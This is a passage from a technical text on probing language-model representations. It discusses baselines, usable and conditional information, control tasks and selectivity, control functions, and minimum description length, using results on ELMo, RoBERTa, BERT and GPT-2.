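With a floor and a ceiling, we can return to Belinkov's question of whether 87.8 is a high score. The following figures are invented. Suppose the property is part of speech, always guessing the most common tag scores 40%, and guessing each word's own most common tag scores 85%. Human annotators agree with the labels 97% of the time, and the best tagger trained for the task scores 90%. The table shows where the probe falls between floor and ceiling, calculated as for the tree-depth task.

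| Floor | Ceiling | Position of 87.8 in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (most common tag) | 97 (annotators) | 84% |
| 85 (each word's most common tag) | 97 (annotators) | 23% |
| 85 (each word's most common tag) | 90 (trained tagger) | 56% |

All three percentages are correct and describe the same probe. A higher baseline makes the result look worse and a lower ceiling makes it look better, so an author can offset a high baseline by choosing a low ceiling.

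Experimenters also have to measure a more demanding floor more precisely, because it narrows the range and so magnifies small errors. If the floor in the last row were 86 instead of 85, the position would drop from 56% to 45%. The same one-point change in the first row would hardly change the position.

### What subtraction hides

So far, comparing a representation with a baseline has meant subtracting one score from the other. This assumes that a good representation contains all the information in the baseline and more, but it may lack some of that information and add information the baseline doesn't have.

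Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives a part-of-speech example in which "record" occurs in one sentence as both a noun and a verb. A probe on static word vectors has to give both occurrences the same tag, and it gets 75% of the words right. A second, made-up representation encodes the tag only for words whose tag in this sentence is not their usual one, and is a vector of zeros for all the others. A probe on it gets 25% right. A probe that receives both representations gets every word right, because the second provides exactly the tags that the word vectors miss. Yet subtracting the word vectors' accuracy from the second representation's gives −50 points, which looks like a clear failure.

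A difference of zero is just as ambiguous. If a baseline and a representation both reach 90% accuracy, they may get the same words right or partly different ones, and the two scores don't show which.

### Usable information

To measure what a representation adds, one needs a quantity that reflects how easily a probe can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one. They start from a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes a representation R and returns probabilities for the possible labels. The uncertainty that remains about a property T is the lowest average loss that the family can approach:

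H_V(T | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](T)]

H_V(T) is the lowest loss when the predictor receives no representation. *Usable information* is the difference between them:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

The predictor family V must allow predictors to ignore their input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains certain linear predictors of a numerical property, usable information equals the R² of linear regression multiplied by the property's variance.

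Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. Take two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the property be whether they match. The two numbers together determine whether they match, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can only use a weighted sum of the numbers, and no weighted sum separates matches from mismatches. The best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. Suppose a later layer computes the product ab, which is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. A linear probe on the product can classify every pair correctly, with confidence as close to certainty as one likes, so the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

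The data-processing inequality fails here because a linear probe cannot multiply its inputs together, so it cannot carry out the layer's computation. If the layer had only taken weighted sums, a linear probe could have absorbed that step into its weights, and usable information could not have increased. Usable information is therefore a reasonable way to describe the work a network does.

It is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N labelled examples differs from the true value by at most

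4·Rad_N + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Rad_N measures how easily the family can fit random noise, and B limits how extreme the predicted log-probabilities may be. No comparable guarantee exists for mutual information with long vectors, but this one is rather loose. With B = 10, 10,000 examples and 95% probability, the second term alone is 0.54 in natural-log units, or 0.78 bits, many times larger than the differences researchers usually report between layers.

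Researchers still use the idea of usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies it to comparisons between representations. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it an "observer-relative" form of information and cites as an advantage that it puts many comparisons on one scale of bits. That scale still needs a floor, and the definition includes one, because H_V(T) is the loss of a predictor that uses only the label frequencies. Positive usable information therefore means the representation beats the weakest floor in this section.

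### Adding the representation to the baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replace that built-in floor with a stronger one. They train one probe on the baseline B together with a block of zeros, and another on the baseline together with the representation. The result is the fall in loss from the first to the second:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

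Since both probes receive the baseline, the representation loses nothing by lacking what the baseline already provides. A little algebra shows how this relates to subtraction:

I_V(R → T) − I_V(B → T) = I_V(R → T | B) − I_V(B → T | R)

The left side is the ordinary difference between two scores. The right side is what the representation adds to the baseline, minus what the baseline adds to the representation. Hewitt's example follows the same pattern in accuracy. The made-up representation adds 25 points to the word vectors and the word vectors add 75 points to the representation, so the difference is −50 points.

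With mutual information, the last term is zero whenever the representation determines the baseline. Subtraction is then exact, so Pimentel and colleagues could use it to measure gains over a baseline. With a limited family of probes, such as linear ones, the term can be large even then, because the probes may not be able to recover the baseline from the representation.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa, a language network closely related to BERT. Its layer 0 holds a static vector for each word or piece of a word, and the next twelve layers add information from context. They used layer 0 as the baseline and trained linear probes for parts of speech (17 tags), grammatical relations, named entities and sentiment. The values below, for the best layer and the last layer, are in bits and follow from the losses they report.

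| Property | Subtraction: best layer | Layer 12 | Conditional: best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

By subtraction, the later layers appear to lose a fifth of the network's advantage on parts of speech, but the conditional measure falls by only 4%. Nearly all the information that becomes harder to read was already supplied by the word's own vector, while information from context remains accessible through the last layer. For grammatical relations, the decline is 14% by subtraction and 10% by the conditional measure. The two measures give similar results for named entities and sentiment, and both show that sentiment becomes much harder to read in the last layer. Hewitt and colleagues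 saw a similar effect on parts of speech in ELMo, an older recurrent network.

These differences are small when measured in accuracy. On parts of speech, the probe's accuracy falls from 97.6% at layer 4 to 96.9% at layer 12, or from 97.7% to 97.5% with the word vectors added. One result in the tables also suggests the size of the estimation error. Adding an input can never raise the lowest achievable loss, but the reported loss for named entities at layer 8 rises from 0.168 to 0.171 bits when the probe also receives layer 0. Differences of a few thousandths of a bit are therefore probably noise. The loss at layer 12 on parts of speech falls by 0.045 bits when the probe also receives the word vectors, which is well above that level.

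Conditional probing can also mislead. Suppose the baseline is the property plus a random number, and the representation is just that random number. The representation alone contains no information about the property, but a linear probe given both can recover the property exactly by subtracting the random number from the baseline. Conditional probing therefore gives the representation a high value. The measure shows how much a representation helps someone who already has the baseline, which may be more than the representation contains by itself. Reporting the plain score alongside the conditional one would reveal such a case.

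### A baseline built for one question

Standard baselines don't suit every question, and experimenters sometimes have to build their own. For example, *Excess Separability* (2026) examines whether a model's activations reveal that test questions leaked into its training data. The obvious method is to train a probe to distinguish suspect questions from questions the model has certainly not seen, but the probe may succeed just because the two sets differ in topic, style or length.

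The study therefore builds the best classifier it can from differences that have nothing to do with what the model remembers. Its inputs are averaged token vectors from before the first layer, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and the share of digits, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model gives to the text. On WikiMIA, a widely used test that compares older Wikipedia text with newer text, this classifier scores about 86% without using activations from the model's layers, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that scored 80% there would be well above chance but worse than this baseline. When the task is to tell the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large text collection, apart, the same classifier scores between 49% and 52%, so chance is a fair baseline for that comparison.

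Even this baseline fails when one simply subtracts it. In simulations with no leak, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raised false alarms in 3% of cases when the baseline used 96 features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. Adding features weakened the baseline because the number of questions stayed the same, so the classifier had more weights to estimate from the same data. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%.

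The study's solution is to look at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. It takes a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, with weights that add up to zero, so subtracting the same baseline from every layer doesn't change the sum. It then estimates how accuracy would vary across layers without a leak by splitting the unseen questions into two groups that differ on the surface and training probes to tell the groups apart.

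This second baseline is also an estimate, and a noisy one. On a model whose makers had deliberately put test questions in its training data, one of four comparisons seemed to detect the leak, with a p-value of 0.0075. Recomputing the baseline with different random splits showed that it varied more than the test had allowed for. Once the test included this variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and the study reports no detection. Because the test missed a known leak, its null results on other models are weak evidence that nothing leaked.

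### Who sets the floor

The experimenter chooses the baseline and usually hopes to beat it. No standard requires a particular baseline, and readers can't tell from the claim alone whether the baseline was weak. For example, "The network beats the baseline on tense" is true whether the network leads by 39.5 points over always guessing the most common label or by 0.4 points over averaged word vectors.

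The claim being tested narrows the choice of baseline. A claim that training taught the network something has to be tested against an untrained network. A claim that the network uses context is better tested against static word vectors, and better still with conditional probing, which doesn't penalise the network for passing on less information about the word itself. A claim about one leaked test set may need a baseline that nobody has built before.

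A baseline should get the same range of probes as the representation, the same labelled data and as much tuning. Neglecting any of these lowers the baseline's score and widens the representation's apparent lead. Even when both are treated equally, the size of the lead can depend on the amount of labelled data. Zhang and Bowman compared a language model with an untrained network, using the same probe and the same data for both. The language model's lead on parts of speech was either 2.9 points or 19.5, depending on how many labelled sentences the probes received. Reporting only the larger figure would have given readers an exaggerated impression, even though the comparison was fair.

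## Control tasks and selectivity

Probes on Zhang and Bowman's untrained network may have done well partly by memorising facts about words, such as that "the" is a determiner. Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe can memorise by giving it a second task, the *control task*, which it can solve only by memorising an answer for each word.

### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang's main example starts from part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags. For each word *type*, meaning a vocabulary entry such as "run", they draw one of the 45 tags at random and assign it to all of the type's *tokens*, its individual occurrences in the text. If "run" gets the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in both "they run" and "a long run", in the training and test sentences alike. They draw tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so that the two tasks have similar label frequencies.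 They then train the same kind of probe on the same vectors, once with the real tags and once with the random ones.

The random tag of "run" doesn't help predict the tag of "walk", so the probe has to learn a separate tag for every word type and recognise the type from each vector. The training data gives no information about the tags of words missing from it. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the tag from the training data for known words and the most common tag for new ones. If 3% of test tokens are new words and the most common tag is right for 15% of those, the table is 97.45% accurate without learning anything about language.

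*Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A highly selective probe predicts the real tags well but memorises arbitrary ones badly, so Hewitt and Liang treat its accuracy on the real task as better evidence about the representation.

### Which probes memorise

They tested this on ELMo with probes trained on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-annotated English. The table shows results for ELMo's first recurrent layer.

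| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on real tags and by 21.6 on random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that even the small gain on real tags may come from the probe's greater capacity. The linear probe also memorises a lot, since it gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

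Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also increased selectivity at the right strength. Training on fewer sentences did too, at least for parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was at the time the most popular way to limit a probe. It made the linear probe more selective, but lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 for the probe with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the probe with two. Dropout can improve performance on new sentences without stopping the probe from memorising words, because most words in the new sentences also appear in the training sentences.

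In Hewitt and Liang's other task, the probe finds the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "black" depends on "car" in "a black car". The answer is a position in the sentence, so a fixed random tag can't serve as a control. Instead, they randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words using a single matrix of weights, found 89.0% of the real edges and 82.4% of the control edges, for a selectivity of 6.6. With one hidden layer the figures were 92.3% and 93.0%, so the probe did slightly better on the random rules than on English grammar. With two hidden layers they were 93.9% and 92.0%. (These figures come from the table of results. The running text gives the plain bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, which the table lists for the version with dropout.)

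Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. The evidence is weaker once they tune the probes for selectivity. The probe with one hidden layer then drops to 90.5%, below the tuned bilinear probe's 91.0%. Only the probe with two hidden layers still scores higher, at 92.8%, and its selectivity is just 3.0.

### Two layers of ELMo

Several earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers on both accuracy and selectivity, and included an untrained recurrent network that takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The control accuracies below are calculated from the accuracies and selectivities they report.

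| Representation | Linear: real | Control | Selectivity | One hidden layer: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that probes use the identity of the word as a clue to its part of speech. This clue is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors. The probe's higher accuracy on the first layer may therefore not mean that this layer represents parts of speech better.

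Hewitt and Liang explain the untrained network's results in the same way. It scores almost as well as ELMo's second layer on parts of speech, and slightly better when the probe has a hidden layer. They argue that probes on the second layer must still get their accuracy from something ELMo learned, because those probes are worse at recognising words.

This is plausible, and later work on conditional probing gives it some support. When Hewitt and colleagues also gave the probe the word's own vector, the decline in ELMo's later layers shrank. But selectivity alone does not establish the explanation. The second layer's 5.4-point lead in selectivity comes entirely from its accuracy being 6.0 points lower on the control task, which outweighs its 0.6-point loss on the real task.

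A representation can become more selective without gaining any information about parts of speech. Suppose a layer starts giving "sofa" and "couch" the same vector. Both are nouns, so the probe still tags them correctly. In the control task they usually have different random tags, so the probe now gets at least one of them wrong, and selectivity goes up.

The control task also shows only that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The probe trained on real tags might have ignored word identity and found a direct representation of part of speech. For dependency edges, the second layer's advantage is not consistent. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, although they write that the second layer's advantage holds for every probe.

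"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" leaves open which of ELMo's first two layers represents parts of speech better. This seems right, because accuracy measures how well a probe can do with everything in the vector, while selectivity measures how far that exceeds what the probe could do by memorising words.

### Should a probe be allowed to memorise?

Pimentel and colleagues want the strongest possible probe and reject choosing probes by selectivity. They object that a control task doesn't resemble language, because it removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere. They also object to penalising probes for memorisation, since learning a language requires memorising its words.

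The second objection does not seem to apply to selectivity. Speakers do memorise words, but selectivity measures what the *probe* memorises from its labelled sentences. If the probe learned from those sentences that "the" is a determiner, the fact that it labels "the" correctly is no evidence that the network had learned this.

The two sides also interpret the probes' mistakes differently. Hewitt and Liang found that the probe with a hidden layer often mislabels singular names ending in -s, such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that it combines separate signals that a word is a name and that it is plural, which a linear probe is less able to do. Pimentel and colleagues see the mistakes as a reason to use an even better probe, since stronger probes make fewer mistakes overall. However, the two probes' scores on parts of speech differ by only 0.1 points,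 which is too little to show that either reflects the network more accurately.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues do agree that probing needs a control. They keep the real labels and change the representation instead. A *control function* c turns the representation R into a simpler one, and the *gain* is the information about the property T that this step loses:

G(T, R, c) = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

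Their control functions replace each vector with a fixed one for the word it represents. This removes the context, in effect making the control a static word-vector baseline, so the gain measures what the context contributes. They estimate the gain by training the best probes they can on both versions and subtracting the cross-entropy on the original vectors from the cross-entropy on the fixed ones.

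They applied this to a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, with fastText vectors as the control. In labelling parts of speech, BERT beat the control in only five languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. The largest gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean. In labelling grammatical relations, which depends more on context, BERT beat the control in all eleven. The gain was at most 12% of the initial uncertainty about the label (0.55 of 4.48 bits, in English), and it was below 5% in five languages.

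The estimates for the other six languages, including Basque, are negative only because the probes had too little data to fit BERT's vectors well. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most words are unambiguous enough to tag without context, which makes part of speech a poor test of a network that processes whole sentences.

The choice of control function matters as much as the choice of any other baseline. Pimentel and colleagues also tried a control that gives each word its own vector, initialized randomly and trained with the probe. Unlike fastText vectors, these don't encode similarities between words before the probe is trained. BERT beat this control on parts of speech in all eleven languages. In Tamil, where the probes had only 6,329 training tokens, BERT lost to fastText by 0.11 bits but beat this control by 0.99 bits.

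### Do the two controls agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. They measure selectivity by cross-entropy instead of accuracy and derive

control loss − real loss = I(T;R) − KL(p ‖ q) + KL(p_c ‖ q_c) + constant

where KL(p ‖ q) is the probe's own error on the real task and KL(p_c ‖ q_c) its error on the control task. The estimated gain equals the true gain with the same kind of correction, one error subtracted and another added. If a probe fits the real and control tasks about equally well, the errors cancel, and both methods give a good estimate up to a constant.

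The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. That would be true if each token had its own random label, but Hewitt and Liang give all tokens of a word type the same label, so a vector that identifies the word also determines its control label. Any control loss is then due to the probe's own error, and a perfect probe would have none. Its loss on the real task can't be below zero, so its selectivity would be zero or negative on every such representation. Selectivity can be positive only because probes are limited, and its value depends on how they are limited.

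Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity and gain using more than 10,000 probe settings on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish. Some rules of thumb held under both criteria, such as that smaller probes are usually better and that a little weight decay helps. But the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlate no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. A more natural reading is that no two of these criteria rank probe settings in much the same order.

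### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. This seems to imply that control accuracy should stay the same when the representation changes. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and a copy with all its parameters reset to random values.

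They also tried an alternative to probes. They trained a series of vectors to place before the input so that GPT-2 produced the tag as its next token, without a separate classifier. This method appears in the table as "prompting".

| Method | Trained GPT-2: real | Control | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2: real | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
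| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

When Li and colleagues replaced the trained network with the untrained one, control accuracy fell by 24 points for the probe with hidden layers and by 13 points for the linear probe. A probe has to recognise a word to memorise its tag, and the trained network's vectors made this easier. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, control accuracy was higher with the untrained network, but that network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues randomised everything.

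Prompting shows why control accuracy should not be taken as a measure of the method alone. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods. Yet on untrained GPT-2 it tags hardly better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns very little of the real task by itself. Its control accuracy is probably high because it can use the whole trained network to memorise.

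The random tags are not in the representation, so the probe has to learn them during training. How easily it learns them depends on both the probe and the representation, as Hewitt and Liang themselves assume when they explain the difference between ELMo's layers. This makes selectivity hard to use for choosing a probe, because a selectivity figure depends on the probe, the representation and the dataset together.

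There is also no agreed threshold for high selectivity. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) probed RoBERTa and got 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control task. They accepted the selectivity of 33 because it was in line with Hewitt and Liang's probes. But they used 17 tags instead of 45, and a different network and text collection, so their selectivity is only loosely comparable with Hewitt and Liang's.

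### From words to whole texts

A control task works because words recur in training and test data, so a probe can memorise a random tag for "run" in training and use it again in the test. Most sentences occur only once, so a random label for each sentence gives the probe nothing to reuse. Even a probe that memorised every training label would score at chance on new sentences, and selectivity would be accuracy on the real task minus chance.

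The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) recommends reporting control-task baselines but describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which blurs this distinction. Hewitt and Liang explicitly contrasted their method with labelling each example at random, because they wanted the control to have a structure that a probe could learn.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a study of language models that answer from retrieved documents, tested its probes with shuffled labels, which lack such structure. The probes were trained on a three-way label for the state of the evidence. They scored between 69% and 91% on real labels, depending on the model, but averaged 33.2% on shuffled ones, almost exactly chance, with every model within about a point of chance. This is a useful check for errors such as test examples leaking into the training set.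 It doesn't show that the probes are bad at memorising or that they ignore shortcuts such as the topic of the text, because shuffling also destroys the link between the label and any shortcut.

The same caution applies to *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), which found much lower accuracy on randomly sampled labels in five tasks about word meaning and concluded that its probes were highly selective. If the labels vary from one example to the next, any probe would appear selective. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, assigns each question one fixed random answer from A to D. Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer and below 10 at another position that was supposed to help it reason. This contrast is informative, but if the test questions are new to the probe, subtracting chance accuracy would show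 much the same contrast.

A control closer to the original method identifies what repeats between training and test, and gives each repeated item a random label. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states in a model's written-out reasoning lead to success. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore assigns each position a random label, shared by all states at that position, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words.

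The study's other control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but randomises which questions succeed. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a successful state above a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must use information other than position.

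*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control for networks that track a changing state through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It swaps whole series of labels between sequences, so each series keeps its internal order but no longer matches its input. Control probes reached the accuracy expected from position alone, about 50% on odd versus even and 24% on a task with nested brackets. Probes with the real labels scored at least 99.97% on both.

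Sometimes the real label is a fixed function of the word. The number of r's in "strawberry" is always three, so a probe could memorise it just as it memorises a random tag. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how language models count letters, uses no control task and ensures that no word or token from the probe's training data appears in its test data. This prevents the probe from looking up words, but not from using clues that generalise, such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter.

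For whole texts, such clues are often the main concern, and a surface baseline tests for them more directly than random labels do. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks its probes of short stories in several ways. It shuffles the training labels, compresses the hidden states to 64 random features, tests the probes on kinds of scenario absent from their training data, and trains a separate classifier only on sequences of three to five characters from the text. Of these checks, only the character-based classifier measures how well the labels can be predicted without the language model.

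### Numbers

Numerical properties raise a separate problem, because a probe's error in kilometres or millions of people has no natural scale on which to subtract one task from another. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from their names. As a control, they randomly reassigned the true values among the places, and they replaced selectivity with a ratio:

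probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

The result is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 if the probe does no better than on the shuffled values, and negative if it does worse. For the coordinates of cities, a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.67 on Word2Vec, an older set of static word vectors, and between 0.42 and 0.59 on five newer networks. Even with these scores, the average error across the models was 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

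Another option is to keep selectivity as a difference but compute it from R², the share of the variation in the numbers that the probe explains. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* for properties such as word frequency in a text collection. When the property concerns a pair or triple of words, they assign the random value to the whole pair or triple, so that the probe can still memorise it. But R² on new data has no lower limit, and it is negative when the probe predicts worse than always guessing the average would. If the control probe scores −0.2 and the real one 0.5, selectivity is 0.7, higher than the score it was supposed to correct.

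The ratio has a similar weakness. When Liétard and colleagues used linear probes to predict the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the six models, at 0.37, but also the largest error on the real task. It ranked first only because its error on the shuffled populations was even larger.

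## Measuring how easily a property can be extracted

Zhang and Bowman saw a wide gap between trained and untrained networks only after they cut the probes' labelled data to 1%. Hewitt and Liang saw a wide gap between real and random tags only with small or linear probes. In both experiments, the size of the gap depended on how much the experimenters restricted the data or the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose a measure of how easily a property can be extracted, called *description length*. It accounts for the amount of data and the complexity of the probe, so experimenters don't have to restrict either by hand.

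### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

Suppose Alice has a representation and a label for each of n words, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and she uses no pattern in them, she needs n log₂ K bits, or about 5.5 bits per word if the labels are 45 part-of-speech tags.

If Alice and Bob share a probe, Alice can use short messages for the labels to which the probe gives high probability. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a label with probability p, so the average number of bits per label is the probe's cross-entropy. But Bob doesn't have the probe yet. If Alice trained a huge probe that memorised every label, the labels would take almost no bits, but she would have to send Bob the probe. Description length includes the bits for both the labels and the probe, and Voita and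 Titov calculate it in two ways.

With the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights. Most weights don't need to be exact, so she describes them with a probability distribution β, which is wide where precision matters little. She and Bob have agreed beforehand on a prior distribution α. The length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a representation, yᵢ its label and θ a set of weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the expected cost of the labels. Training chooses β to make the sum as small as possible. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours weights of zero, so training also removes hidden units that cost more bits than they save.

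With the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on its architecture, random seed and training procedure. She sends a first block of t₁ labels without compression, and both of them train the same probe on that block. She uses this probe to encode the next block, after which both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on through S blocks:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their representations), for i = 1 to S−1

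Here θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A representation gets a short code if a probe can learn the property from few examples, because Alice then needs fewer bits to encode all the later blocks.

An example with eight binary labels, sent in blocks of 2, 2 and 4, shows the arithmetic. The probabilities are those the probe assigns to the correct label.

| | First 2 labels | Next 2 labels | Last 4 labels | Total |
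|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation A: probability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | |
| Representation A: cost in bits | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 2.9 |
| Representation B: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | |
| Representation B: cost in bits | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.95 | 6.9 |

Without compression, the eight labels take 8 bits. In the last block, both probes assign each correct label a probability above one half, so both are 100% accurate there. The code lengths differ because the probe on A learned sooner and became more confident.

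### Real and random tags in bits

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo. They used Hewitt and Liang's data and random tags, and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before any context is added. The code lengths are in kilobits, for about 950,000 words.

| Layer | Accuracy: real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Online code: real | Random | Variational code: real | Random |
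|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On layer 1, the probe is only 5.6 points more accurate on real tags than on random ones, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to send. The variational code also indicates roughly how large a probe each task needs. On layer 1, training kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

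On layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, although the code for the random tags is much longer. Voita and Titov say that description length gives the right result here and accuracy the wrong one. This criticism of accuracy seems too harsh. A word vector determines the random tag of any word in the training data, while the real tag can also depend on context, which layer 0 lacks. The accuracies correctly reflect this difference, while the code lengths reflect how many labels the probe needs in order to learn an arbitrary tag for each word.

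Description length ranks the layers more reliably than accuracy. Accuracy was higher on layer 1 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but higher on layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%). The two layers' code lengths stayed well apart across five seeds. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The online code for real tags took 87 to 96 kilobits on layer 1 and 107 to 116 on layer 2, so layer 1 always had the shorter code. But the length for random tags on layer 1 ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, so a single code length, like a single accuracy, can depend heavily on the probe.

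### Trained and untrained ELMo

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. Accuracy at predicting parts of speech from layer 1 was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the copy, and the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits respectively. The code length for layer 0 was 462 kilobits.

They conclude that the untrained network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This is true if the gain is measured by the compression ratio, which is the length of the uncompressed labels divided by the length of the code. The ratio is 24.5 for layer 0, 38.5 for the untrained network and 58.8 for the trained one. But compared with layer 0, the untrained network saves 168 kilobits and the trained network saves 270, so the untrained network achieves 62% of the trained network's saving. Bits seem the better unit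 for this comparison because they are what Alice saves. The trained network is still clearly better, but by a smaller factor than when the gain is measured by compression ratio.

Voita and Titov also report that their two codes agree and that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven properties they tested, but their table has a few exceptions. For named entities, the variational code takes 27 kilobits on layer 1 and 30 on layer 2, while the online code takes 27 and 26. The codes also order the layers differently for classifying the relation between two expressions, where the variational lengths are 8.0 and 8.4 and the online lengths are 8.8 and 8.6. For coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code is longer on the trained layer 2 than on its untrained copy (56.8 against 54.3). Most of these differences are small, and the two codes agree on the large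 ones.

### Why description length and selectivity disagree

Measured by description length, ELMo's layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2, since its online code takes 96 kilobits and layer 2's takes 115. Selectivity gives the opposite ranking, both in Hewitt and Liang's results and in Voita and Titov's table, where layer 2 scores 7.9 points and layer 1 scores 5.6.

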